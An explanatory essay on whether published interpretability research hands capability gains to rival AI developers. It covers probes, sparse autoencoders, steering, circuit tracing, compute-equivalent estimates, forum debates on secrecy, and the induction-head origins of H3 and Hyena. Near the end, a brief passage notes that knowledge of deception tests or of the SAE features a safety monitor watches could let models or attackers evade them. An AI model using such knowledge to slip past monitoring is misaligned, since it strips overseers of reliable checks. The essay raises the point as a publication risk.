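# Does interpretability research give competing AI developers new capabilities?

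## What interpretability tools do and what would count as a capability gain

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The field exists because developers choose a model's design and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical parameters, and no one specifies what each one does. Researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits try to work out what the parameters do. Many hope to catch deception or dangerous knowledge before a model is released to the public. They publish much of what they learn.

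Competing developers read the same interpretability papers, and a tool that shows how a model works might also help them build a better one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists monitoring and control among the field's possible uses, but also faster inference (running a finished model), better choice of training data and cheaper training methods. Capability leakage is a capability gain that a competitor gets from work shared for safety reasons. Whether it happens, and how much, depends on what the tools do and what counts as a gain.

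### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. It processes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token position. This list is called an activation, written here as x. Most language models are transformers, which combine two kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, and attention layers move information between positions.

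An attention layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head scores every token up to that point for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. In symbols, position i receives Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j and aᵢⱼ is the weight on it. Some heads have recognisable functions. For example, induction heads continue a repeated sequence. Some tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, receive heavy weight regardless of their meaning.

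*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both would produce the same answer, so only examining the model's internals can show which one happened.

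### Four tools

A probe is a linear classifier on activations. To build one for "Texas", a researcher would collect many sentences, label each by whether it concerns Texas, record the model's activation x for each at one layer, and fit a weight vector w and an offset c so that p = σ(w·x + c) is near 1 for the Texas sentences and near 0 for the rest. (The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The finished probe takes very little compute to run, because the model computes x anyway. But probes detect correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe that found "Texas" in the Dallas prompt would therefore not show whether the model used Texas to reach Austin. The researcher must also know in advance which concept to look for.

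With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to name the concept first. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. An SAE is a small second network that converts each activation x into a list of feature strengths f, usually with many more entries than x. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), which means it multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adds an offset b and sets every negative result to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the feature directions dᵢ weighted by their strengths, x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, though some versions instead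 cap how many features can be active at once. An activation from the Dallas prompt might be rebuilt from "Texas", "capital city" and a handful of other features. Researchers assign these labels afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is active.

An SAE loses some information when it rebuilds a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, and its language-modelling performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The Dallas study used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a tool similar to an SAE that learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers.

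Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its parameters, by replacing an activation x with x + av. The vector v is the direction for some concept, and a sets the strength, with a negative value suppressing the concept. The direction can come from a probe's weights, from an SAE's dictionary, or from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text. The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company amplified the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model bring up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar on the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland, and the model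 then answered "Sacramento".

That swap is also a causal test, the kind researchers use to trace a circuit, a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The researcher picks a task, alters one component's activation at a time, and keeps the components whose alteration changes the output. Guessing what each one does and testing the guess takes longer. In the Dallas example, when the team inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. The pattern fits a two-step computation, although the team also found shortcut reasoning running alongside it. The example was chosen from the method's successes, and the method gave the team satisfying insight on only about a quarter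 of the prompts they tried.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes newer tools called verbalisation methods, in which a second language model receives the first model's activations and puts their content into words. Probes, SAEs, steering and circuits have the longest record of attempted practical use.

### What a developer can share

"Publishing interpretability research" covers several different acts, some of which help a rival much more than others. The table illustrates them with the Dallas case.

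| What the developer shares | In the Dallas case | What a competitor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | The model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" | An idea for a product or design that follows from it |
| A method | The procedure for tracing the circuit | Engineers, compute and a model of its own |
| Code | Software that runs the procedure | Compute and a model of its own |
| Trained artefacts | The weights of the transcoder, or of an SAE | The exact model on which the developer trained them |
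| Access to internals | Permission to view and change one model's activations | A use for that particular model |

Interpretability methods transfer easily between organizations. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reproduces a technique published by another company, Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic released a further study of Claude's internal representations, and the outside commentaries on it by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the findings. The replication did not require Claude's parameters because it used an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

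Trained artefacts are far less portable. Each training run produces different internal representations, so the list of numbers that represents "Texas" in one model is generally meaningless in another. An SAE for a closed model is therefore of little use to anyone except the model's owner, while an SAE for an open-weight model is available to every company that builds on that model. Any gain from an open-weight model's SAE may go more to the model's customers than to its developer's rivals.

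### Three forms of capability gain

A capability gain is better performance at equal cost, equal performance at lower cost, or a function that users value and did not have.

If a new technique makes training more efficient, a developer can keep its budget and get a stronger model, or get a model of the same capability for less money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the performance effect and the access effect. Lower costs matter for competition because they let more developers reach a level that only the leaders could afford before. In the paper's model of these effects, though, developers with the largest budgets keep their lead when everyone receives the same improvement, so a competitor can gain from a rival's published research without catching up.

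Cost here has to include the cost of running the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) examines a technique that generates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the one that a second model rates highest. On one benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. That expense could be well worth it for a research problem but impractical for a free chatbot.

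A new function may not improve any test score. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where opaque models cannot be used because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. A model with a reliable explanation of its reasons could be sold for this purpose even if it were no better at predicting defaults. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", and tells competitors who dislike the prospect to invest in the field themselves.

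### Measuring a gain in units of compute

Improvements are measured in units that cannot be compared directly, such as exam points, seconds per answer, or prediction error. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it. They then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the higher score without the technique. The gain is the ratio C′/C.

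For language models the conversion can run through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute, L ∝ C^(−0.05), when developers divide the compute well between model size and data. Now suppose that some insight from interpretability yields a trick that cuts loss by 1 per cent. The compute multiplier k that would have done the same satisfies

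k^(−0.05) = 0.99, so k = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22.

The trick lowers loss by about as much as using 22 per cent more compute would. Because the exponent relating loss to compute is tiny, each further reduction in loss takes much more hardware, so even a 1 per cent improvement matters. For comparison, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites savings equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 times the compute from a newer family of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training.

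These numbers are illustrative, and the 1 per cent does not come from an actual interpretability result. The calculation also ignores irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the fuller law as L = L∞ + AC^(−α), with L∞ as the floor, and treats it as a local description that can change from one training regime to another. One well-known fit, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, put the floor at 1.69 and the exponent on the remaining loss at about 0.154. With those values, a 1 per cent cut for an imaginary model with a loss of 2.0 removes 0.02 of the 0.31 that is reducible. The same arithmetic then gives k ≈ 1.54, so the estimated value of the same trick rises from 22 per cent to 54 per cent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also warns that fits without a floor can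 understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Compute-equivalent figures can therefore distinguish a small gain from a large one, but they are too imprecise for finer comparisons.

Compute multipliers can also mislead about breadth, because a large multiplier on one task can occur without general improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, improved instruction-following as much as increasing compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but did not improve performance on many other language benchmarks.

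### Four questions for each case

A published tool and a better model can appear in the same year even if they are largely unrelated. We can distinguish capability leakage from coincidence by asking four questions.

1. Did the interpretability work cause the advance? Engineers often find a trick by trial and error, and researchers explain it later. An explanation that arrives after the trick cannot have produced it, though it may help someone refine it. The most direct evidence is a design that its inventors derived from a finding and say so. Steering meets that standard, since Sharkey and colleagues trace it to the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. A citation in a list of related work is much weaker evidence.

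2. Did it beat the baseline? The baseline is the simplest existing method for the same task. A developer who wants a chatbot to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can write that request into the prompt, and steering has to do better than the prompt before it counts as a gain. Sharkey and colleagues ask for fair comparisons on real tasks that nobody has cherry-picked, and report that interpretability techniques had not proved consistently useful in the few such tests available in early 2025. They add that a tool can be worth having without outperforming the alternatives. That is reasonable for safety work, but a competitor who already owns an equally good method has gained nothing. The baseline should also include the other improvements that a developer already uses, because gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a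 set of well-known training improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. Together the improvements delivered 7.9-fold.

3. Did it hold at large scale? Academic experiments mostly use small models, and a gain there may shrink, persist or grow in a commercial one. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design, rose from 7.9-fold at a modest target for loss to 29-fold at a more demanding one. A bundle of later refinements to the transformer gave roughly the same proportional saving at every size they tested. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so even this evidence about scale needs extrapolation to reach the models that companies sell.

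4. Could a competitor use it? Part of the answer lies in what the developer shared. The "Texas" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku are no help to a company that cannot open Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the tracing method works on any model whose activations the company can view. The rest depends on the competitor. It may use a different architecture, it may have found the same trick privately, or it may lack the compute at which the trick pays off. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than small ones, which suggests that the rivals best placed to profit from an open publication are often those already near the front.

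## The arguments for and against expecting capability leakage

Researchers argued about capability leakage before they had many cases to examine. Much of the argument took place in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate each other's ideas and plans. People there distinguish capability research, which makes models more powerful, from alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Most count interpretability as alignment research, but they disagree about whether publishing it helps alignment more than capability.

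### Why good interpretability might leak

*The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) starts from the observation that a model nobody understands is harder to improve. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways interpretability could lead to more capable models. First, an attempt to make a network more interpretable might directly make it more capable. Second, a finding might prompt someone else to invent a better design. Third, the tools might speed up ordinary development. For example, an engineer who can see whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept can move on to the next attempt sooner. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no examples of the first, but they knew of two of the second, both papers on model design whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's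 work on induction heads had been a core motivation.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought there were only two examples because the tools were still poor. The commenter called alignment and capability "all one tech tree", a term from strategy games for the chart of which inventions depend on which. The argument is that aligning a model takes roughly the same understanding as improving it, and that nobody can tell in advance which insights will serve only one of these purposes. A tool good enough to help much with safety would therefore also help with capability, just as the physics behind nuclear reactors is also the physics behind nuclear bombs. A contributor who signed as Lucius wrote that researchers should understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Lucius expected anyone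 with that knowledge to be able to build far better models, because developers had found the existing designs mostly by guesswork.

People with very different hopes for interpretability accept some version of this view. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critique of the safety arguments for the field, grants that successful interpretability "could certainly prove useful for capabilities". Goodfire's *Intentional design* (2026), which proposes using interpretability to guide training, calls the approach "an extremely deep tech tree".

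The best reply is that the tech-tree argument shows that the two benefits grow together, but not which is larger. If doubling a tool's quality doubles both the safety benefit and the capability gain, the ratio between them stays the same. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, now at Google DeepMind, accepted that the two are correlated in his comments for Hobbhahn and Chan. He still favoured publishing, because he thought interpretability far better on net than most capability work. It is also unclear whether anyone will reach the depth of understanding that Lucius had in mind. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. If he is right, both the largest leak that people feared and the largest safety benefit are less likely.

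Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, adds a premise about timing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capability. But he expects that if it ever succeeds enough to matter, it will lead to serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. He therefore argues that researchers should keep private any understanding that could significantly advance the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models. Soares still supports interpretability research, thinks it much more important to stop people publishing direct capability research, and acknowledges that secrecy slows research down. His premise about timing makes the tech-tree argument a reason for secrecy, but it is hard to test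 before the insights arrive.

Another argument for expecting leakage is that most people who pick up a general insight will use it to build stronger models, because far more people work on capability than on alignment and capability is easier to improve. A commenter on Soares's post relayed a reason to expect this to get worse. Developers have made most of their progress by trial and error with model designs, which costs more as models grow, so they have more reason to look for ideas in interpretability papers.

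But the ease of capability research also counts against this argument. A developer who already knows many ways to improve a model may gain little from one more, while a single workable approach could help a great deal with a safety problem that has no known solution. Some people who worry about leakage therefore recommend narrower research, such as work on how models represent values, over general studies of how transformers compute.

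Other critics judge a project by whether it gives people more control over a model. They consider interpretability dangerous when it makes training cheaper, or when it reveals more about how a model reasons without providing a reliable way to change that reasoning. They consider it less dangerous when it helps people steer the model, or makes the model safer but less powerful. They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary laboratory that studies only interpretability. If the laboratory publishes nothing, its work makes no other developer's models safer. If it shares results with a few leading companies, those companies can use them to build stronger models, and if it publishes, everyone can.

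The control test gives odd results for some tools. A probe that detects deception fails because it changes nothing inside the model, yet it could give a developer grounds not to release that model. Steering passes easily, although customers might well pay for a model they can adjust. Hobbhahn and Chan take nearly the opposite view of probes, placing them among the less risky techniques because detecting something rarely has major implications for how to build a model.

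### Why published work might leak little

The simplest argument for publishing is that few people work on interpretability and very many work on capability, so sharing a result speeds up the smaller field by a larger proportion. Suppose the two fields have 100 and 10,000 people. A paper that saves each field one person-year of work saves interpretability 1 per cent of its annual effort and capability research 0.01 per cent. But a general tool that makes everyone in both fields 1 per cent more productive speeds them up equally, so interpretability does not catch up. The argument is therefore strong for narrow results and weak for general-purpose tools. Interpretability has also grown since people first made this argument. Wiblin describes an expansion from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

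Publishing interpretability research also attracts people to the field. An academic at the University of Melbourne commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's post that colleagues already producing many machine-learning papers might switch to interpretability if it looked interesting or prestigious. The academic thought they would probably drift towards work with both safety and capability uses, but that this was still better than what they were doing. People can also leave interpretability for other work. In the comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024), one participant argued that many young researchers choose interpretability partly because it trains them for well-paid engineering jobs. If so, a company could gain capable staff from a rival's open research culture without using any of its findings. Others in the discussion doubted that companies fund interpretability for this purpose.

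Another argument for expecting little leakage is that direct work on capability is more efficient. People who are trying to improve models will usually find improvements before people who are trying to do something else, especially when the first group is large and well funded. The history of the field gives this some support, because several important advances did not require knowing what the individual parts of a trained network do. The Chinchilla study corrected earlier advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Momentum, a standard ingredient of optimisers, came from older mathematics. The inventors of the transformer wanted a design that could do more of its computation in parallel. One defender of interpretability compares the field to trying to improve a country's economy by befriending random citizens, which would teach you something useful, but less than studying interest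 rates would.

In a 2023 exchange on the forum, a participant challenged anyone to name a leading advance that transparency research, another name for interpretability, had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, a language model design whose inventors cited the work on induction heads, but added that it would matter only if Hyena delivered what its inventors promised. The same challenge came up a year later under *A rocket interpretability analogy*, where one commenter denied that anyone had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", meaning one that would not have happened otherwise.

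Another participant replied that a list of inventions leaves out influence on how people think. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began one of the first systematic attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, has shaped how many engineers understand those networks. A good linear algebra textbook also improves machine-learning research, though nobody can name a model it made possible. The first commenter answered that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example. Such diffuse influence may be real, but it would be very hard to measure, and it can't support a claim about how large the capability leak is.

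Interpretability's poor record of improving capabilities could also mean that the tools are not yet good enough to help anyone. Hobbhahn and Chan raised this possibility in 2023, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still describes the field's practical impact as limited. It attributes this partly to incentives, since interpretability researchers have no agreed standard of success and get little reward for demonstrating practical value, whereas researchers in most of machine learning must show gains on established benchmarks. The paper calls for this to change. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he would be sad to see a field in which status came from making models better. Practical value can mean safety, but if researchers start to compete on useful applications, the field's past record will become a worse guide to future leakage.

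The last argument against secrecy is that it would slow the development of interpretability tools. 1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's post, argued that interpretability is a technology as well as a theory, and that people who favour secrecy overlook this when they imagine one great insight completing it. Technologies improve because people use them. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks, got better through thousands of contributions, complaints and small corrections. An interpretability library could improve in the same way, but only if it is public. 1a3orn expected a public library to increase capability, but preferred a world where, after five years, capability was six months further ahead and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

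That is a reasonable trade if people do look and what they learn makes the models safer. But wide use of the tools would also speed up ordinary capability development. The objection is more persuasive for software than for theory, because a private theoretical insight can remain useful to the few people who know it, while a private tool misses the improvements other users would have made. Some defenders add that if models do become stronger through better understanding, they will at least be easier to understand. However, developers would soon modify the new designs by trial and error, and a system built from well-understood parts can still behave in ways nobody understands.

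### Deciding case by case

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer. They ask researchers to weigh how easily a piece of work advances alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. A fundamental insight into how networks learn deserves the most caution because it could change how developers design or train models, while a paper that finds another circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk.

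How cautious researchers need to be determines how widely they should share their work. They can circulate a private document among trusted colleagues, post on a specialist forum, upload a preprint or submit to a major conference. Each step reaches more people who care mainly about capability, though even a forum post can go viral. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing work with high capability potential to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. They advise caution by default because nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it. They also tell beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm.

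A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let B be the safety progress that open publication would bring, p the chance that capability developers make use of the work, and C the amount by which they would then speed up. Let w be the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for one month of faster capability. The net value of publishing is

B − w·p·C,

so publishing beats silence when p is less than B/(wC). Suppose that B is 2 months and C is 6 months. For someone who sets w at 1, publication is worthwhile if the chance of leakage is below 33 per cent. For someone who sets w at 3, the limit is 11 per cent.

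Another option is to share within a trusted group. In this example, doing so keeps half the safety benefit and cuts the chance of leakage to a fifth. All the numbers are invented, and the values are in months of safety progress.

| Chance of leakage if published | Weight on capability (w) | Publish openly | Share within the group | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.97 | Publish |
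| 5% | 3 | 1.10 | 0.82 | Publish |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.85 | Publish |
| 25% | 3 | −2.50 | 0.10 | Share within the group |

Two people who agree that leakage is unlikely can both publish even if they disagree about how bad it would be, but once leakage becomes fairly likely, that disagreement determines whether they publish. Several of the arguments above are claims about these quantities. The record of few capability gains suggests a low p, 1a3orn's point about tools suggests a high B, and Soares expects both p and C to rise as the field succeeds.

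However, a rare paper could be disastrous even if the average paper does little harm. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm. If one paper in a hundred contains a major capability advance, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of a researcher's first five papers does, so five harmless papers are almost no evidence that the sixth is safe.

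Researchers can also share results privately only if a trusted group already exists. Soares wants a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Commenters suggested non-disclosure agreements, lists of approved people and a private forum, but Lucius pointed out that little of this infrastructure existed. When someone asked how the idea would work beyond a single organisation, one supporter of secrecy admitted they had no better answer than keeping results inside one research group. Newcomers would lose the most, since they have no trusted colleagues to send them the private documents.

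Nanda and Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, think researchers often decide too late whether to publish. If a project would be too dangerous to publish, they say, it is often better to work on something else. This avoids the need for secrecy, but it also rules out fundamental work that may turn out to be necessary for safety.

Publication carries risks besides capability leakage. Developers who read how researchers test for deception can train models to pass the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that attackers who know which SAE features a safety monitor watches could write inputs that avoid activating them. The survey advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the danger warrants it, but argues that this does not justify restricting interpretability research in general.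 Evading a monitor does not improve a rival's model, so these harms should be weighed separately from capability leakage.

### Advancing everyone and advancing a rival

The calculation treats capability as a single quantity, but a publication can both move the frontier and help a rival catch up. If a leading developer has 100 units of compute, a rival has 50, and a university discovers and publishes a training trick that makes each unit worth 1.2, the leader rises to the equivalent of 120 units and the rival to 60. The frontier moves by 20 per cent, and the leader still has twice as much as the rival. If instead the leader discovers the trick and is already using it, the leader is at 120 and the rival at 50. Publishing then lifts the rival to 60 and leaves the frontier where it was.

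Soares worries that interpretability findings will advance frontier AI capabilities, whichever developer uses them. A company that keeps a finding secret and uses it to train its own models protects its business from rivals but doesn't address this worry. Soares therefore asks the members of his network to promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities, as well as to keep them private.

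*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) makes the same distinction for states. It covers four risks of cooperating on safety research: advancing the global frontier, giving a rival a relative advantage, exposing other sensitive information, and giving a hostile partner a chance to do harm. It then rates four areas of research.

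| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure, such as computing clusters and software | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
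| Evaluations of models | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Interpretability is not among the four, and Bucknall and colleagues give it no rating. Their only example from the field is NNsight, a software package for studying the internals of open-weight models, which they cite as safety infrastructure. They think general research software could help developers advance the frontier but may add little to the large amount of software already available. They also think a rival is less likely to gain an undetected advantage from infrastructure that all the partners share, because the partners can more easily see what the rival is doing. That reasoning would not apply to a published interpretability package, which a company can download and run in private.

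Their reasoning about the other areas suggests that interpretability would probably score worse than verification. Verification scores well because it mostly confirms facts that all parties already know. The risk rises when a method uncovers properties that the developers had not known about, which is the whole purpose of interpretability. Their discussion of evaluations includes a precedent for capabilities leaking. Testers looking for a model's limits use techniques that draw out its best performance, and one of these, telling the model to "think step by step", also improved its results on many ordinary tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their products.

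Governments can also hold a rival back by restricting its hardware. Amodei encourages interpretability research and supports American controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He hopes democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to make interpretability work before they build the most powerful systems. Export controls would also limit what a Chinese developer could gain from a published training trick. A trick that makes compute 20% more effective adds the equivalent of 20 units for a company that has 100, but only 2 for a company that has 10.

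## Circuit findings and the design of new architectures

Hobbhahn and Chan traced two model designs, H3 and Hyena, to interpretability. Both drew on Anthropic's account of induction heads, published in March 2022, and replaced most or all of a transformer's attention with operations that need less compute on long texts. Neither was widely used, but some of the leading open-weight models of 2026 have a similar design. This makes the case the best-documented test of whether a published circuit can end up in a competitor's product.

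### How an induction head works

An induction head makes a model more likely to predict B after A if the sequence A B occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the first paragraph of Harry Potter, where A can be "Mrs" and B "Dursley".

An attention head sets its weights by comparing vectors. It computes a query from the activation at the current position and a key from the activation at each position up to that point, and it gives the most weight to the keys that best match the query. Induction takes two heads in different layers:

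1. At B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it. The activation at B now records that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query for A. Its keys reflect which token preceded each position, so the best match is at B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises the probability that the model outputs B next.

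These steps work for any A and B, even random tokens, so the model has learnt a procedure and not just a list of common pairs. The procedure sometimes causes errors. Once induction heads had formed, the model got better at predicting "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot run two heads in sequence,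 never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not repeat this test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

The team also changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Their "smeared key" blends the key at each position j with the key before it:

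k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α for each head. The key at B then contains information about A without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Smeared keys came directly from a circuit, but they offered competitors little. Any transformer with two or more layers learns induction anyway, and the team estimates that large models do so within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. Learning it slightly sooner would not save much compute.

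### What state space models lacked

The finding was more useful to researchers who wanted to do without attention. Because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, its cost grows with the square of the text's length N. A state space model, which comes from control theory, avoids these comparisons by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

sᵢ = Fsᵢ₋₁ + Guᵢ
yᵢ = Hsᵢ + Juᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, yᵢ is the output, and sᵢ is the summary, called the state. Training sets the matrices F, G, H and J. To generate the next token, the model needs only the current state, whereas attention needs a stored key and value for every earlier token (the KV cache). During training, the whole text is available at once, and each output is a weighted sum of past inputs with weights HG, HFG, HF²G and so on. This is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute in about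 N log N steps for N tokens. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies N² by 10,000 but N log N by only about 167.

In 2022 state space models still predicted text less well than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks explain most of a transformer's in-context learning. In the induction task, the model reads 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. The table gives accuracy for two-layer models on these tasks, then perplexity on web text for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

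| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably remember a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V from its input. It then combines them as

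Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the text contains "a 2" and later "a" again. The shift component holds the last few inputs, so when the model reaches "2" it still has the "a" before it. Multiplying by V lets "2" through because the right key preceded it. The diagonal component stores "2" for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q releases it when "a" returns. This is close to what an induction head does, though H3 never compares all pairs of tokens.

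The team learned from interpretability research which abilities to aim for and got ideas for how to test for them. The parts came from other work, with the diagonal component taken from earlier state space models and the multiplications from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that uses less compute.

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. With two attention layers added, it beat the transformer by one point of perplexity. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task badly without attention, did almost as well as H3 once it also had two attention layers. A layer designed for induction therefore adds little once a model has some attention. The simplest compute conversion from earlier, with Kaplan's exponent and no floor, gives a rough estimate of H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces. Without attention, H3 lowers perplexity from 24.0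 to 21.0, which is equivalent to about 2.4 times the compute. With two attention layers, it lowers perplexity from 19.8 to 19.6, equivalent to about 7 per cent more compute.

The largest hybrid that Fu and colleagues trained had 2.7 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. This comparison is looser than the one in the table because GPT-Neo was an existing public model. After a 1,536-token prompt, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. Training speed depended on FlashConv, a new way of running the Fourier transform on graphics chips. On a benchmark of long sequences, FlashConv raised the speed of S4, an older state space model, from 2.9 to 5.8 times that of a standard transformer. This gain came from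 hardware engineering and did not depend on the discovery of induction heads.

### Hyena and Chan's verdict

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and removed attention altogether. They used recall and induction tasks, which they credit to interpretability research, to identify three properties of attention worth keeping: its operation depends on the input, its parameter count does not grow with the length of the text, and it lets any token influence any later one. They then built a layer with these properties by alternating long convolutions with entry-by-entry multiplication. H3 is the special case with two rounds. The convolutions and the fast methods for computing them again came from signal processing.

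A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile with 20 per cent less computation. A Hyena layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

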